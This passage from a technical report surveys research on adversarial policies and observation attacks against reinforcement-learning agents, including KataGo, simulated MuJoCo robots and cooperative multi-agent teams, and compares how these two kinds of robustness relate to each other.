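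In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues also trained a victim to resist the latest attacker, then trained an attacker to beat that victim. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly, which made the victims of those rounds look robust. But the attacker from round nine could beat every victim in the series. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

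A failed attack is more informative when the attackers have tried several methods and starting points, used a lot of computation, and shown that the same methods succeed against victims with known weaknesses. The effort a successful attack takes is also useful to know, because exploitability doesn't measure it. In Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, Timbers and colleagues attacked a rough approximation of an equilibrium and a player who always folds. The two have almost the same exploitability, 1.01 and 1, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the first.

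### Exploits and stronger players

Any loss below the minimax value counts towards exploitability, whether the opponent found a peculiar flaw or is just better at the game. Developers care about the difference, since nobody would call a Go program fragile for losing to a better one. As Wang and colleagues note, anyone could produce an "attack" on KataGo by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search more deeply. They therefore looked for evidence that their own attackers had won by some means other than being better at Go.

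The attackers beat KataGo, which plays better than human professionals, but lost to human amateurs. This non-transitivity was the best evidence that they were exploiting something specific to how KataGo plays. If general skill had decided all these games, a player that beat KataGo would easily have beaten an amateur.

Wang and colleagues report that training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo, and that it used 600 visits per move in play, while KataGo used 4,096 or more. Using less computation would not be enough evidence of an attack if the attacker did not also lose to amateurs. A more efficient training method might one day produce a better all-round player with a fraction of KataGo's computation, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack.

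The attacker's training computation, as a percentage of the victim's, also depends on how it is counted. Tseng and colleagues later put the figure for the same attacker at 10%. In another of their experiments it was 467%, because they had trained the victim only briefly and had trained a new attacker starting from this one, which Wang and colleagues had already trained at length. If we count only the new attacker's extra training, the figure is about 73%.

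### Three standards for Go programs

Go is too complex for anyone to compute perfect play, so a developer cannot expect to reach an exploitability of zero. Tseng and colleagues propose three standards that a real program might meet.

Under the standard called human robustness, a program must not make losing blunders that a person would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical all-knowing observer, who may stop the game at any point and ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some moves in the program's place. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better, for example by winning a game that the program would lose. The observer picks the moments because the person would need hindsight to know when to step in, and that hindsight would also reveal too much about what to play.

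A program can meet this standard and still lose to a stronger player. Tseng and colleagues apply the standard only to a stated set of opponents, because one can always imagine an absurd opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human. None of the programs they tested met the standard, and they judge that an amateur could defend against the attacks used in the tests almost every time.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the victim in a chosen share of games. The attacker may use no more computation per move than the victim does. Researchers can only find upper limits on this quantity, since somebody may discover an attack that needs less training. For an attacker that wins half its games, one upper limit is the computation used to train the victim, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. An attacker with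 the victim's weights can copy them and needs no training. The limit is far lower than the victim's training computation for the KataGo version that Wang and colleagues attacked. Their attacker took about 10% as much computation to train as the victim and won 97% of its games.

The remaining standard, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly the victim's results against an attacker improve as the victim gets more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this improvement with how much the same extra search helps the victim against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. When KataGo went from 4,096 visits to 10 million, about 2,400 times as many, the attacker's win rate fell only from 97% to 72%.

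A victim can do well on this standard and badly on the other two. One attacker won 81% of its games against the final victim of the nine-round experiment when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096, so more search almost solved the problem. Yet the victim's mistakes at 512 visits were ones a human would easily avoid, and training the attacker took less than 5% as much compute as training the victim.

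### An attacker with partial control

All the attackers so far choose every move of the player they control. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider a weaker attacker, such as a hijacker who meets resistance. The other agent has a normal policy α₀. At each step, the attacker's policy α chooses the action with probability ε, and otherwise α₀ does:

α_ε(b | s) = (1 − ε) · α₀(b | s) + ε · α(b | s)

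Here ε is a probability, whereas for observation attacks it was the size of an alteration. With ε = 0 there is no attack, and ε = 1 gives the adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues. The model also covers agents that normally cooperate with the victim, because the attacker wants the victim to fail either way.

Liu and colleagues propose a way to train victims against such attackers. They define a victim's exploitability as its worst-case score with the sign reversed. They don't compare this score with the minimax value, but that value is the same for every victim in a given game, so their measure ranks victims in the same order as one that made the comparison.

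A small ε can make an attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between robots, Liu and colleagues compared an attacker with ε = 0.2 to one with full control. The victim's observations stayed much closer to normal against the attacker with ε = 0.2. Liu and colleagues chose attackers with equal win rates to make the comparison fair, so the result does not show that an attacker can give up control without winning less often.

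They also prove a bound on the damage. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then

|V(π, α₀) − V(π, α_ε)| ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

This bound has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' bound for observation attacks. In their bound, D measures how far a false observation can shift the victim's choice of action, while here ε limits how far the attacker can shift the other agent's choice. Liu and colleagues infer that an attacker needs a large enough ε to do serious damage, although they acknowledge that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

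The bound is loose enough to undermine the inference. With γ = 0.99, its right-hand side is 20,000ε, while the victim's value can never exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. An attacker with ε = 0.005 controls only one step in 200 on average, yet the bound already allows a loss of 100, the most the victim could have. For any larger ε, the bound is uninformative.

A direct argument gives a tighter limit. Until the attacker first gets control, the game goes exactly as it would without an attack. From that step on, the victim can lose at most all of its remaining reward. Averaging over when the attacker first gets control gives

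loss ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] · ε / (1 − γ + γε)

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, this limit is about 33 out of 100. No formula that uses only γ and ε can give a tighter limit, because some games reach it exactly. In one such game, the victim earns 1 at every step until the attacker first acts, and nothing from that step on. The limit rises to 84 for an attacker that controls one step in 20, and to the full 100 for an opponent that chooses all its own moves.

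## Why the first kind of robustness does not give the second

A guarantee against every false observation in B(s) does not cover an opponent's moves, because those moves are not false observations. The training behind the guarantee might still help in practice, if a victim that stays steady under false observations also does so against strange opponents. There are several reasons, of varying strength, not to count on this. Below, "hardened agent" means an agent whose developers trained it to withstand observation attacks.

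### What an opponent can do that a false observation cannot

Hardening constrains the victim's behaviour only inside B(s). For instance, the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues applies only to false observations within ε of states seen in training. The victim may behave sensibly on inputs further away, but the penalty does nothing to ensure it.

An opponent can easily produce inputs further away than ε. In the robot contests that Gleave and colleagues studied, each robot observes the positions of the other's joints, so an opponent who lies down changes dozens of the victim's inputs by large amounts at once. But unfamiliar inputs are rarely enough to beat a victim. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in two of these kinds of contest, although they won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout. An attacker usually has to search for the unfamiliar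 states that the victim handles badly.

Even a change smaller than ε can matter when an opposing agent causes it, because the victim's observation is then accurate. Suppose a self-driving car's sensors report that the car in the next lane is half a metre closer than a moment ago. The self-driving car should carry on as before if an attacker has falsified the reading, but doing so may cause a crash if the other car really has moved. The sensor readings can be identical in the two cases, so a policy that reacts only to the current reading must respond to both in the same way, and hardening trains it to respond as if the reading were false.

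The opponent also changes what happens next. Suppose it follows a policy α that depends only on the current state. The victim then lives in a world with the transition function

T_α(s, a) = Σ_b α(b | s) · T(s, a, b)

and a different opponent means a different transition function. In an observation attack, the transition function stays the same. The bound that Zhang and colleagues proved compares two returns in the same world, one with true observations and one with false ones. A victim that always does the same thing has D = 0 and loses nothing to false observations, but a new opponent may still reduce its return to the lowest possible.

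Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction. They also distinguish their model from robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the true state but the transition function is the most damaging one in a given set. They consider robust Markov decision processes better suited to changes in physical properties such as mass or length.

An opponent can also plan over a whole game, perhaps giving up ground early to reach a position that the victim plays badly. But an observation attacker can plan too, as the learned adversary in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues did, and the bound covers attackers who plan. Planning is therefore a weaker reason than it first appears. It is mainly a problem for defences trained only against attacks that look one step ahead, such as the fast gradient sign method.

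The 2021 paper also points out that the victim has a different learning problem in each case. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the victim still sees the true state, and learning to beat that opponent is an ordinary Markov decision process. Against a fixed observation attacker, the problem is only partially observable, which makes it harder. A victim that has solved the harder problem cannot necessarily solve the easier one, because it has learned not to rely fully on its observations but has had no practice against different opponents.

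### A game that separates the two

A modified game of rock-paper-scissors, devised for this report, makes the two kinds of robustness easy to compare. The opponent moves first, and the victim reads the move before answering. A victim that reads correctly can win every round, so the minimax value is +1. An observation attacker may replace the reading with any of the three moves, so B(s) always contains rock, paper and scissors.

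The table gives the victim's lowest average score in two cases, when all readings are true and when an attacker controls both the opponent's move and the reading.

| Victim's policy | Lowest score, true readings | Exploitability | Lowest score, false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play rock | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Beat the move it reads | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Beat that move two times in three, otherwise copy it | +2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
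| Play each move a third of the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A victim that always plays rock never reacts to a false reading, so no false reading can change the result if the opponent's move stays the same. But an opponent who plays paper wins every round, so the victim's exploitability is 2, the largest possible when scores run from −1 to +1. Robustness to false observations therefore does not imply robustness to opponents.

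Robustness to opponents does not imply robustness to false observations either. A victim that reads its opponent's move and plays the move that beats it has an exploitability of 0. But if the opponent has played rock and the attacker reports paper, the victim plays scissors and scores −1 for the round instead of +1.

Always playing rock can be one of the best policies against false readings, not just a policy so bad that they can't make it worse. Suppose developers harden the victim against false readings while the opponent picks each move equally often. The attacker can report "rock" in every round, so the victim learns nothing about the real move and averages 0 whatever it plays. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 0 under these attacks. Always playing rock averages 0 whatever the attacker reports, so it is one of the best policies that hardening could produce, even though it is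 also one of the most exploitable in the game.

Playing each move a third of the time guarantees an expected payoff of 0, even if the attacker controls both the opponent's move and the reading. No policy guarantees more, because an attacker who reports "rock" every round leaves the victim with one fixed mix of moves, and no fixed mix guarantees more than 0 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. But the equal mix gives up the +1 that the victim could get from true readings.

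The third row of the table shows that compromises are possible, but raising the score a victim guarantees with true readings lowers the best score it can guarantee with false ones. For any mix of moves, the victim's average scores against rock, paper and scissors add up to 0. Suppose a victim guarantees an average score of g when its readings are true. When it reads a move, it must score at least g against that move, so its scores against the other two add up to −g or less. The lower of these two scores is at most −g/2, and an attacker who controls both the move and the reading can always force it. The policy in the third row reaches this limit exactly, with g = 2/3. Above g = 2/3, the worst-case score falls faster, until at g = 1 a victim that wins every round with true readings can lose every round with false ones.

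This conflict arises because the victim needs accurate readings to play well. In the usual game, where both players move at once, the victim has nothing useful to read. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0 there, and no false reading can affect it, so one policy can have both kinds of robustness.

### Making the perturbation set larger

If opponents cause observations outside B(s), developers might try to enlarge B(s) to include every observation an opponent could cause. In the second-mover game, B(s) is already that large, and the victim's best guarantee under false readings falls to 0, which it can achieve by ignoring the opponent.

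The same thing happens in any game. If B(s) contains every state, the attacker can show the victim the same observation throughout, and a victim without memory can then only play one fixed mix of actions. A robot limited in this way can hardly walk. Zhang and colleagues restrict B(s) for a similar reason. They observe that unlimited alterations can make the problem trivial, so B(s) normally contains only neighbouring states, which ensures that the observation still carries information.

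Enlarging B(s) also does not give the victim practice in responding to what other opponents really do, because the training still uses the same opponents, or none. In the second-mover game, always playing rock remains one of the best results of such training, however large B(s) is.

### Training against disturbance forces

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, does change the environment during training. While a simulated robot learns its task, a second network learns to apply forces that destabilise it. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the second network's reward directs it towards sequences of states in which the robot receives the least reward. The two networks are players in a Markov game, and the robot receives true observations. Pinto and colleagues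 wanted robots that could cope with altered mass or friction, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method can improve both this ability and the robot's ordinary performance.

The forces alter the true state, so the method deals with part of what observation attacks leave out. In terms of the formula above, the robot practises under many transition functions instead of one, but only those that a limited push can produce. A robot wrestler trained this way might cope better with being shoved. But if its opponent lies down out of reach, no force acts on the wrestler, and it has to respond to a posture that it never saw in training. Similarly, a goalkeeper trained with pushes does not learn from them which way a real striker will shoot.

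Developers could widen the set of disturbances until it included everything an opponent can do, but this would amount to training against opponents. Proving that a controller withstands every disturbance in a set is even harder. Gleave and colleagues noted in 2019 that methods for proving this were practical only in simple environments where the disturbance had few dimensions.

There is also evidence that training on false observations can help an agent cope with a changed world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) compared ordinary agents with agents trained partly under gradient-based attacks on their observations. Both groups trained for the same number of steps with the same physical settings, and the tests then varied those settings. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agents trained under attack earned considerably more reward across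 a range of cart masses and pole lengths. They also did better with the HalfCheetah robot.

This result suggests that training on perturbed observations can sometimes help with changes in the world. But an opponent can search for the agent's weaknesses and adapt to its play, while a heavier cart can't. It is also unclear why the agents improved. They may simply have benefited from more varied experience, since Zhang and colleagues later found that this type of training does not reliably protect agents against strong observation attacks.

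### Opponents who act only through the victim's view

The two problems are most alike when an opponent can affect the victim only by being seen. Suppose the state is (x, y), where x contains everything that determines the victim's progress and reward, and y is the position of the opponent's body. If x changes only through chance and the victim's own actions, the opponent can do harm only by choosing which y the victim sees. This is in effect an observation attack whose perturbation set contains (x, y) for every position y the opponent can reach.

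A guarantee for observation attacks carries over to this case. Let D_y be the most that the victim's action probabilities can change, in total variation distance, when y changes and x does not. By the same direct argument that gave the corrected bound for observation attacks, the victim's returns against any two opponents differ by at most

2 · R_max · D_y / (1 − γ)²

If the victim ignores y, D_y is 0 and no opponent of this kind can affect it. Consistent with this, Gleave and colleagues found that their adversary lost nearly every game of You Shall Not Pass once they hid its position from the victim.

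However, ordinary hardening does not make D_y small. It keeps the victim's actions steady for changes up to ε, but an opponent's body can move much further than that. Even if the action probabilities shift by at most one percentage point over each distance of ε, they could shift by 50 points over a distance of 50ε. The one-point limit may also fail at intermediate positions if the victim never encountered them in training.

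In other respects such an opponent is weaker than an observation attacker. It cannot alter what the victim senses about its own joints or the ball, and it must move its body continuously from one position to the next. A defence designed for this opponent would keep the victim's actions steady over the opponent's whole range of movement, but only against changes in the inputs that describe the opponent. This might work where the opponent is irrelevant to the task, but in most contests the opponent can affect the outcome directly, as when a goalkeeper stops the ball or a wrestler pushes the victim.

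### Both attacks in one framework

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses one method for both kinds of attack. In tasks with a single robot, the adversary alters the victim's input by a limited amount. In two-player games, it controls the opposing robot, which Zheng and colleagues describe as indirectly influencing what the victim observes. In both cases, the victim is frozen, and the adversary doesn't know its weights or training rewards. The adversary learns only from whether the victim succeeds at its task.

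Earlier adversaries of both kinds explored by adding random noise to their own actions, and could settle for a mediocre attack. Zheng and colleagues instead pay the adversary a bonus for exploring. They tried four bonuses, which reward the adversary for:

- reaching a wide variety of states;
- reaching states that its earlier versions seldom reached;
- drawing the victim towards a chosen bad state;
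- acting differently from its own earlier versions.

An additional rule reduces the weight of the bonus when the attack on the victim starts to get worse.

In the single-robot tasks, Zheng and colleagues attacked agents that had been hardened in several ways. RADIAL penalises a policy if an alteration within the size limit could make a worse action look better than the chosen one. WocaR estimates the agent's worst-case return during training and adjusts the policy to raise it. The table shows average scores for Hopper and for Walker, a two-legged robot. "Lowest" is the score under the most damaging observation attack tested. The attacks included the four bonuses and an older method.

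| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, lowest | Walker, no attack | Walker, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 80 | 4,472 | 895 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 | 1,282 | 4,487 | 3,072 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 3,291 | 1,536 | 3,842 | 2,868 |
| RADIAL | 3,740 | 1,622 | 5,251 | 4,376 |
| WocaR | 3,616 | 1,646 | 4,156 | 2,740 |

Hardening helped a great deal, but even the best Hopper agent lost more than half its score. The most damaging attack varied between agents and tasks. For agents with alternating training, memory and the penalty, the attack with a bonus for reaching new states did the most damage on Walker, while the one with a bonus for approaching a bad state did the most on Ant, where it cut the score from 5,359 to 2,611.

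In the two-player game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary controlled a blocker trying to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. It won 83.91% of its games, compared with 59.64% when Zheng and colleagues ran Gleave and colleagues' method themselves. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because Gleave and colleagues had reported an 86% win rate for their adversary in the same game. In a penalty shootout, the corresponding win rates were 56.96% and 47.02%.

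The adversary trained with the older method collapsed on the ground, but the one trained with the exploration bonus learned to intercept the runner and make it fall. Getting in the runner's way changes its movement directly, as well as what it observes. Describing the opponent as an indirect influence on observations is therefore accurate for the first adversary but leaves out much of what the second one does.

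In Zheng and colleagues' study, the hardened agents all came from tasks without an opponent, and the victims in the two-player games had all learned by ordinary self-play. We therefore can't tell from their results how well a hardened agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Hardened agents under other changes

Other researchers have tested hardened agents on changes outside the perturbation set. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the screens of Atari games in simple ways that require no knowledge of the victim. These included changing the brightness, blurring the picture, rotating it by a few degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two and adding compression artefacts. Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents hardened by the smoothness penalty or by RADIAL.

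Hardening sometimes made the agents more fragile. The hardened agents lost almost all of their score over a wide range of brightness changes, while the ordinary agent lost almost none. They also did worse than the ordinary agent across wide ranges of rotation, contrast and compression. Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies than hardening.

That conclusion is too broad for the results. In a separate comparison on Bank Heist and Pong, nearly every change ruined nearly every agent's performance, but in the exceptions the hardened agents did better. Blurring lowered the ordinary Bank Heist agent's score by about 98%, but lowered the score of the agent with the smoothness penalty by only 0.3%. Korkmaz had set the strength of each change using tests on ordinary agents, which may have given the hardened ones an advantage. The experiments suggest that making an agent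 steadier inside B(s) sometimes makes it steadier outside B(s) too, and sometimes makes it less steady there.

A plausible explanation for the losses is that training against the usual attacks, which mainly add fine, high-frequency detail, may have moved some of the weakness to broad changes such as brightness. In an earlier study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), Korkmaz computed the smallest alterations that would change an agent's action. For hardened agents, these were concentrated at low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across large parts of the picture. The training didn't remove all of the original weakness either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2022), Korkmaz found that hardened agents were still sensitive to some of the same directions of change as ordinary ones.

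A brighter screen changes what the agent sees but not where anything is. These experiments therefore test whether hardening extends beyond B(s), not how a hardened agent responds when the world itself changes.

The study that comes closest to comparing the two kinds of robustness is about teams of cooperating agents. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 18 tasks, including handling objects with robot hands, flying drones, controlling traffic and regulating the voltage of a power grid. They used three learning algorithms and varied one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate, which gave 34 models. They then tested the models, without further training, under 13 kinds of disturbance. With five random seeds and additional tests of how well teams recovered, they ran 82,620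 experiments.

Six of the disturbances altered observations and six altered actions. To alter actions, Li and colleagues mixed a different policy into the behaviour of one team member with weight 0.2, or of all members with weight 0.1. The added policy acted at random, picked the most harmful action at each step, or had learned to do as much harm as possible over the whole episode. The mixture has the same form as the partly controlled attacker of Liu and colleagues. When applied to one member, the learned policy resembles an adversarial policy that controls a teammate part of the time.

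Li and colleagues then checked whether the models that withstood one disturbance also withstood the others. Robustness to altered observations did not reliably predict robustness to altered actions. They call the two uncorrelated, but their statistical test supports only the weaker claim that correlations between the two kinds of robustness were lower than those within each kind. Among the algorithms, MADDPG, which adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, was more robust to altered actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with altered observations. Li and colleagues also mention EIR-MAPPO, which trains teams to withstand altered actions but leaves them vulnerable to altered observations. This is the converse of the failure discussed in this section, and it agrees with the second-mover game.

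Li and colleagues also found that under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best without any disturbance were the most robust, though this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. General skill can therefore make two kinds of robustness look connected when neither causes the other. They also measured correlations among models that had received no hardening, so we can't tell from their results whether hardening a particular agent would change how it copes with a hostile one.

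### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, in which hardened agents play against opponents trained to beat them. The parts for it exist. Gleave and colleagues attacked publicly available robot policies that had learned by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps, and each of their adversaries needed only 20 million. Researchers could continue training the same policies instead of starting again. A reasonable version of the test would go as follows:

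1. Take the runner from You Shall Not Pass and train four copies of it for the same number of further steps. Give the first ordinary self-play, the second the smoothness penalty on all its inputs, the third the penalty only on inputs that describe the opponent, and the fourth disturbance forces.
2. Confirm that the copies with a penalty withstand observation attacks better than the ordinary copy, and that all four do about equally well against normal blockers. Otherwise a difference in general skill could explain the results.
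3. Freeze each copy and train new adversaries against it, using the methods of both Gleave and Zheng and several random seeds.
4. Compare how often the best adversary beats each copy. Then hide the adversary's position from the runner and play again, to find out how much of the damage comes from what the runner sees and how much from physical interference.

Each copy needs newly trained adversaries, because an old one may fail against a retrained victim that is still easy to exploit, as happened with KataGo. A failed attack proves little, so a high adversary win rate against hardened runners would be stronger evidence than a low one.

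Robustness will most likely transfer only in part. The penalty should give some protection against a blocker that wins by lying in a strange position, particularly if the penalty covers the whole range of positions the blocker can take. It should do little against a blocker that gets in the way, and might even make the runner slower to dodge. If hardened runners instead resisted both kinds of blocker, the second-mover game would still show that the two kinds of robustness are logically independent, but this would matter much less to people who build robots.

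## Simulated robots beaten by what they see

Gleave and colleagues tested their attack in games where a robot can move its own body freely but cannot tamper with its opponent's sensors. In two of the games, they found attackers that beat well-trained robots without ever standing up.

### Cheap attackers in four games

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and come from earlier work by Trapit Bansal and colleagues, who also published their trained players. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, which the goalkeeper wins if it stays near the goal and the kicker fails to score. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two humanoid robots, and Sumo Ants is the same match between four-legged ones. A wrestler wins if it is still standing when the other has fallen. In every game, each player observes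 the positions and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on them, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

The victims had learned by self-play, practising against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims, trained five attackers against each from different random starting points, and kept the best. Each attacker trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim had, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a positive reward for a win, a negative one for a loss or draw, and nothing before the end of the game.

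In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker won 86% of its games, while the blocker from the runner's self-play training won 47%. In a Nash equilibrium, no other blocker could have done better against the runner, so self-play had not reached one. The attacker drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The attackers in Kick and Defend also stay on the ground.

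In Sumo Humans, a wrestler who falls loses, so the attacker kneels in a stable position in the centre of the arena instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the kneeling attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents. In the original game, a wrestler who fell before being touched only drew. Gleave and colleagues had changed this rule, which would have hidden some of these failures.

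Later reruns of the attack in You Shall Not Pass were less successful. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an online article about an independent replication, reports that its attacker won 71% of games. Zheng and colleagues got about 60%, and Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, got 51%, hardly better than the normal blocker. Both groups were using the attack as a baseline for their own stronger methods, so they had less reason to maximize its win rate. The weakness seems real, but the original 86% is the highest of these results.

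### Hiding the attacker from the victim

A blocker on the ground might still win by physically obstructing the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the runner's network and the blocker's policy unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
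|---|---|---|
| From self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% or less |

The masked runner, which could not see its opponent, did worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but won 99% of its games against the attacker. The attacker's earlier wins therefore came from how the runner responded to seeing it, not from obstruction, since the attacker was just as much of an obstacle to the masked runner.

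Which runner is better therefore depends on the blocker, even in a game where one might expect a simple ranking from weak to strong. Gleave and colleagues point out that extra information never harms an ideal Bayesian decision-maker, which can always ignore what is useless. The runner's trained network, however, had not learned when to ignore its opponent.

The test doesn't show that masking makes a runner robust, because Gleave and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the masked runner, and a normal blocker already beats it in most games. The test also doesn't identify which features of the attacker's posture cause the fall, or why the network reacts to them.

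The replication got the same result in You Shall Not Pass. The masked runner won 99.2% of its games against the attacker, while its win rate against the normal blocker fell from 50.9% to 19.3%. But in the other games, masking generally made the victims play worse. One kicker won about 60% of its games against a motionless goalkeeper without masking, and 0.5% with it.

The replicators trace this difference to how the mask handles the opponent's position, which a victim observes relative to its own. They kept the relative position constant, so the opponent appeared to move along with the victim. According to them, Gleave and colleagues had updated the relative position as the victim moved, so that the imaginary opponent stayed in one place. The original version seems the better test, since a goalkeeper that glides along with the kicker is itself a very strange thing to see. The failures in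 the replication are therefore only weak evidence against the original explanation. Still, the best evidence for that explanation comes from one game and one victim.

### Unfamiliar opponents

Novelty alone probably doesn't make the runner fall over, though it had presumably never practised against a blocker in a contorted heap. Opponents that moved at random or not at all almost never beat the runner or the wrestlers. The replication had the same result in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner beat both kinds of opponent in more than 98% of games.

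The same two opponents did much better in Kick and Defend. A goalkeeper that does nothing still wins whenever the kicker misses, so this exception is due more to the kickers' misses than to the effect of strange opponents. In the replication, one kicker won 60% of its games against a motionless goalkeeper, 58% against a normal one and 38% against an attacker. The normal goalkeeper barely reduced the kicker's win rate, while the attacker reduced it by about 20 percentage points.

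Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity of the hidden units in the victims' networks over 20,000 time steps of play against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to it. They then used the model to estimate how likely the victims' activity was against other opponents. Activity against the attackers was the least likely, and it varied more from step to step than activity against random opponents.

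These measurements don't explain the losses. Random opponents caused activity that was almost as unlikely, yet the victims usually beat them. In Sumo Humans, even some ordinary opponents caused activity as unlikely as the random ones. A monitor that flagged unusual activity would therefore flag many harmless opponents.

### How many inputs the attacker controls

An attacker with more joints can change more of the victim's inputs. Gleave and colleagues expected this to make victims more vulnerable, as research on image classifiers had suggested, and tested the idea by comparing the two sumo games. The victim observes the position of an Ant's joints as 15 numbers and that of a humanoid's joints as 24. The attackers did much worse in Sumo Ants. In the replication, they failed against all four Ant victims.

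The result fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies differ in more than their number of joints. A humanoid balances on two legs, so one bad step may bring it down. An Ant stands on four legs close to the ground, so the opponent could disrupt its policy just as much without making it fall. A cleaner test would keep the same body and vary how many of the opponent's joints the victim observes.

Some designs already limit this part of the input. In *RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), humanoid robots learn to box, and the researchers have run the resulting policies on real machines. The network that chooses tactics receives the positions of each robot's fists relative to the other's torso. An opponent that twisted its legs into a strange position would not change these inputs. Yin and colleagues judge the boxers by their win rates against other training methods. Those win rates do not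 measure exploitability, so it is unknown whether the boxers are harder to confuse as a result.

### An adversary that can only be seen

Victims can be vulnerable even when the attacker controls very few of their inputs. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) built a small world in which a robot must carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes the exact positions of everything as about a dozen numbers, two of which give the human's position. The human cannot get in the robot's way or move its boxes, so the best policy is to ignore the human.

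The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 for each time step, for up to 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, and all of them came close to the maximum of 6. They then trained three human adversaries against each robot. Some adversaries lowered a robot's average return by as much as 126%, to below zero.

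The adversaries won by loitering in a small area near the edge of the map, which made the robot stop moving. In a typical failure, it froze on the way to the second box for the rest of the episode. A robot that delivers one box and then waits until time runs out scores only about 0.5 points. Each adversary trained for 800,000 steps, as many as the robot itself, whereas the attack on the humanoids needed comparatively little training.

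An adversary could also reduce the returns of robots it had not been trained on. One robot's average return fell by 6.05 against an adversary trained on a different robot, and in some pairings such an adversary did more damage than the one trained on the target robot. An attacker might therefore develop an attack using a substitute for the target, as Huang and colleagues had done with altered Atari screens.

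Lim and Soh traced the robots' problem to the simulated human they trained with. It changed direction at random on every step, so it tended to stay near its starting point, and the robots rarely saw it at the edge of the map. When the human kept each direction for 5 to 15 steps, it covered far more ground. Robots trained with this human averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary in the test. Their networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had learned to respond to it harmlessly rather than ignore it.

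This experiment is a real case of an opponent that acts only through the victim's view. The robots needed to act steadily for every position the human could take, and practice with enough of those positions taught them to do so. Unfamiliarity also played a larger role here than in the humanoid contests, because filling the gap in the robots' experience removed the weakness. The same remedy is much harder to apply to a humanoid opponent. Dividing each input into ten ranges gives 100 combinations for two inputs and 10²⁴ for 24. Many of these are physically impossible, but no training run could cover the rest.

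### Attackers that look almost normal

Liu and colleagues object that the attacks on the humanoids are easy to notice, since a single still image of the contest is enough to reveal one. Their RoboSumo comparison showed that an attacker with partial control can win as often as one with full control while changing the victim's observations much less. In three versions of the game, they also measured how much an attack changed the distribution of states, or how often each state occurs. Attackers with control at 30% and 70% of steps changed it much less than one with full control.

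Liu and colleagues' theory gives less support than these measurements do. They prove that an attacker with control probability ε changes the frequencies of states by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), summed over all states. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the limit is informative only if the attacker controls fewer than about 1% of steps.

They also prove that the transition probabilities the victim faces, averaged over the other robot's actions, change by no more than the other robot's policy does. With ε = 0.2, the probability of any event at the next step can change by at most 20 percentage points. But this limit applies to each step separately. Over a match of several hundred steps, a monitor with a model of the victim's normal environment could combine many small differences to detect an attack that looks normal in a single image.

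The sumo results show that a victim can lose without seeing anything as odd as an opponent lying in a heap, but they don't show how it loses. The robots push each other, so a wrestler with partial control could win with a well-timed shove or by confusing its opponent. Playing the same matches against a masked victim would help distinguish these explanations, provided the victim can still wrestle when masked.

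### Retraining against the attacker

Developers who discover an attacker can train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues did this with two copies of the runner in You Shall Not Pass. One practised only against the attacker, and the other practised against either the attacker or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. The attacker's win rate against both copies fell from about 87% to about 10%.

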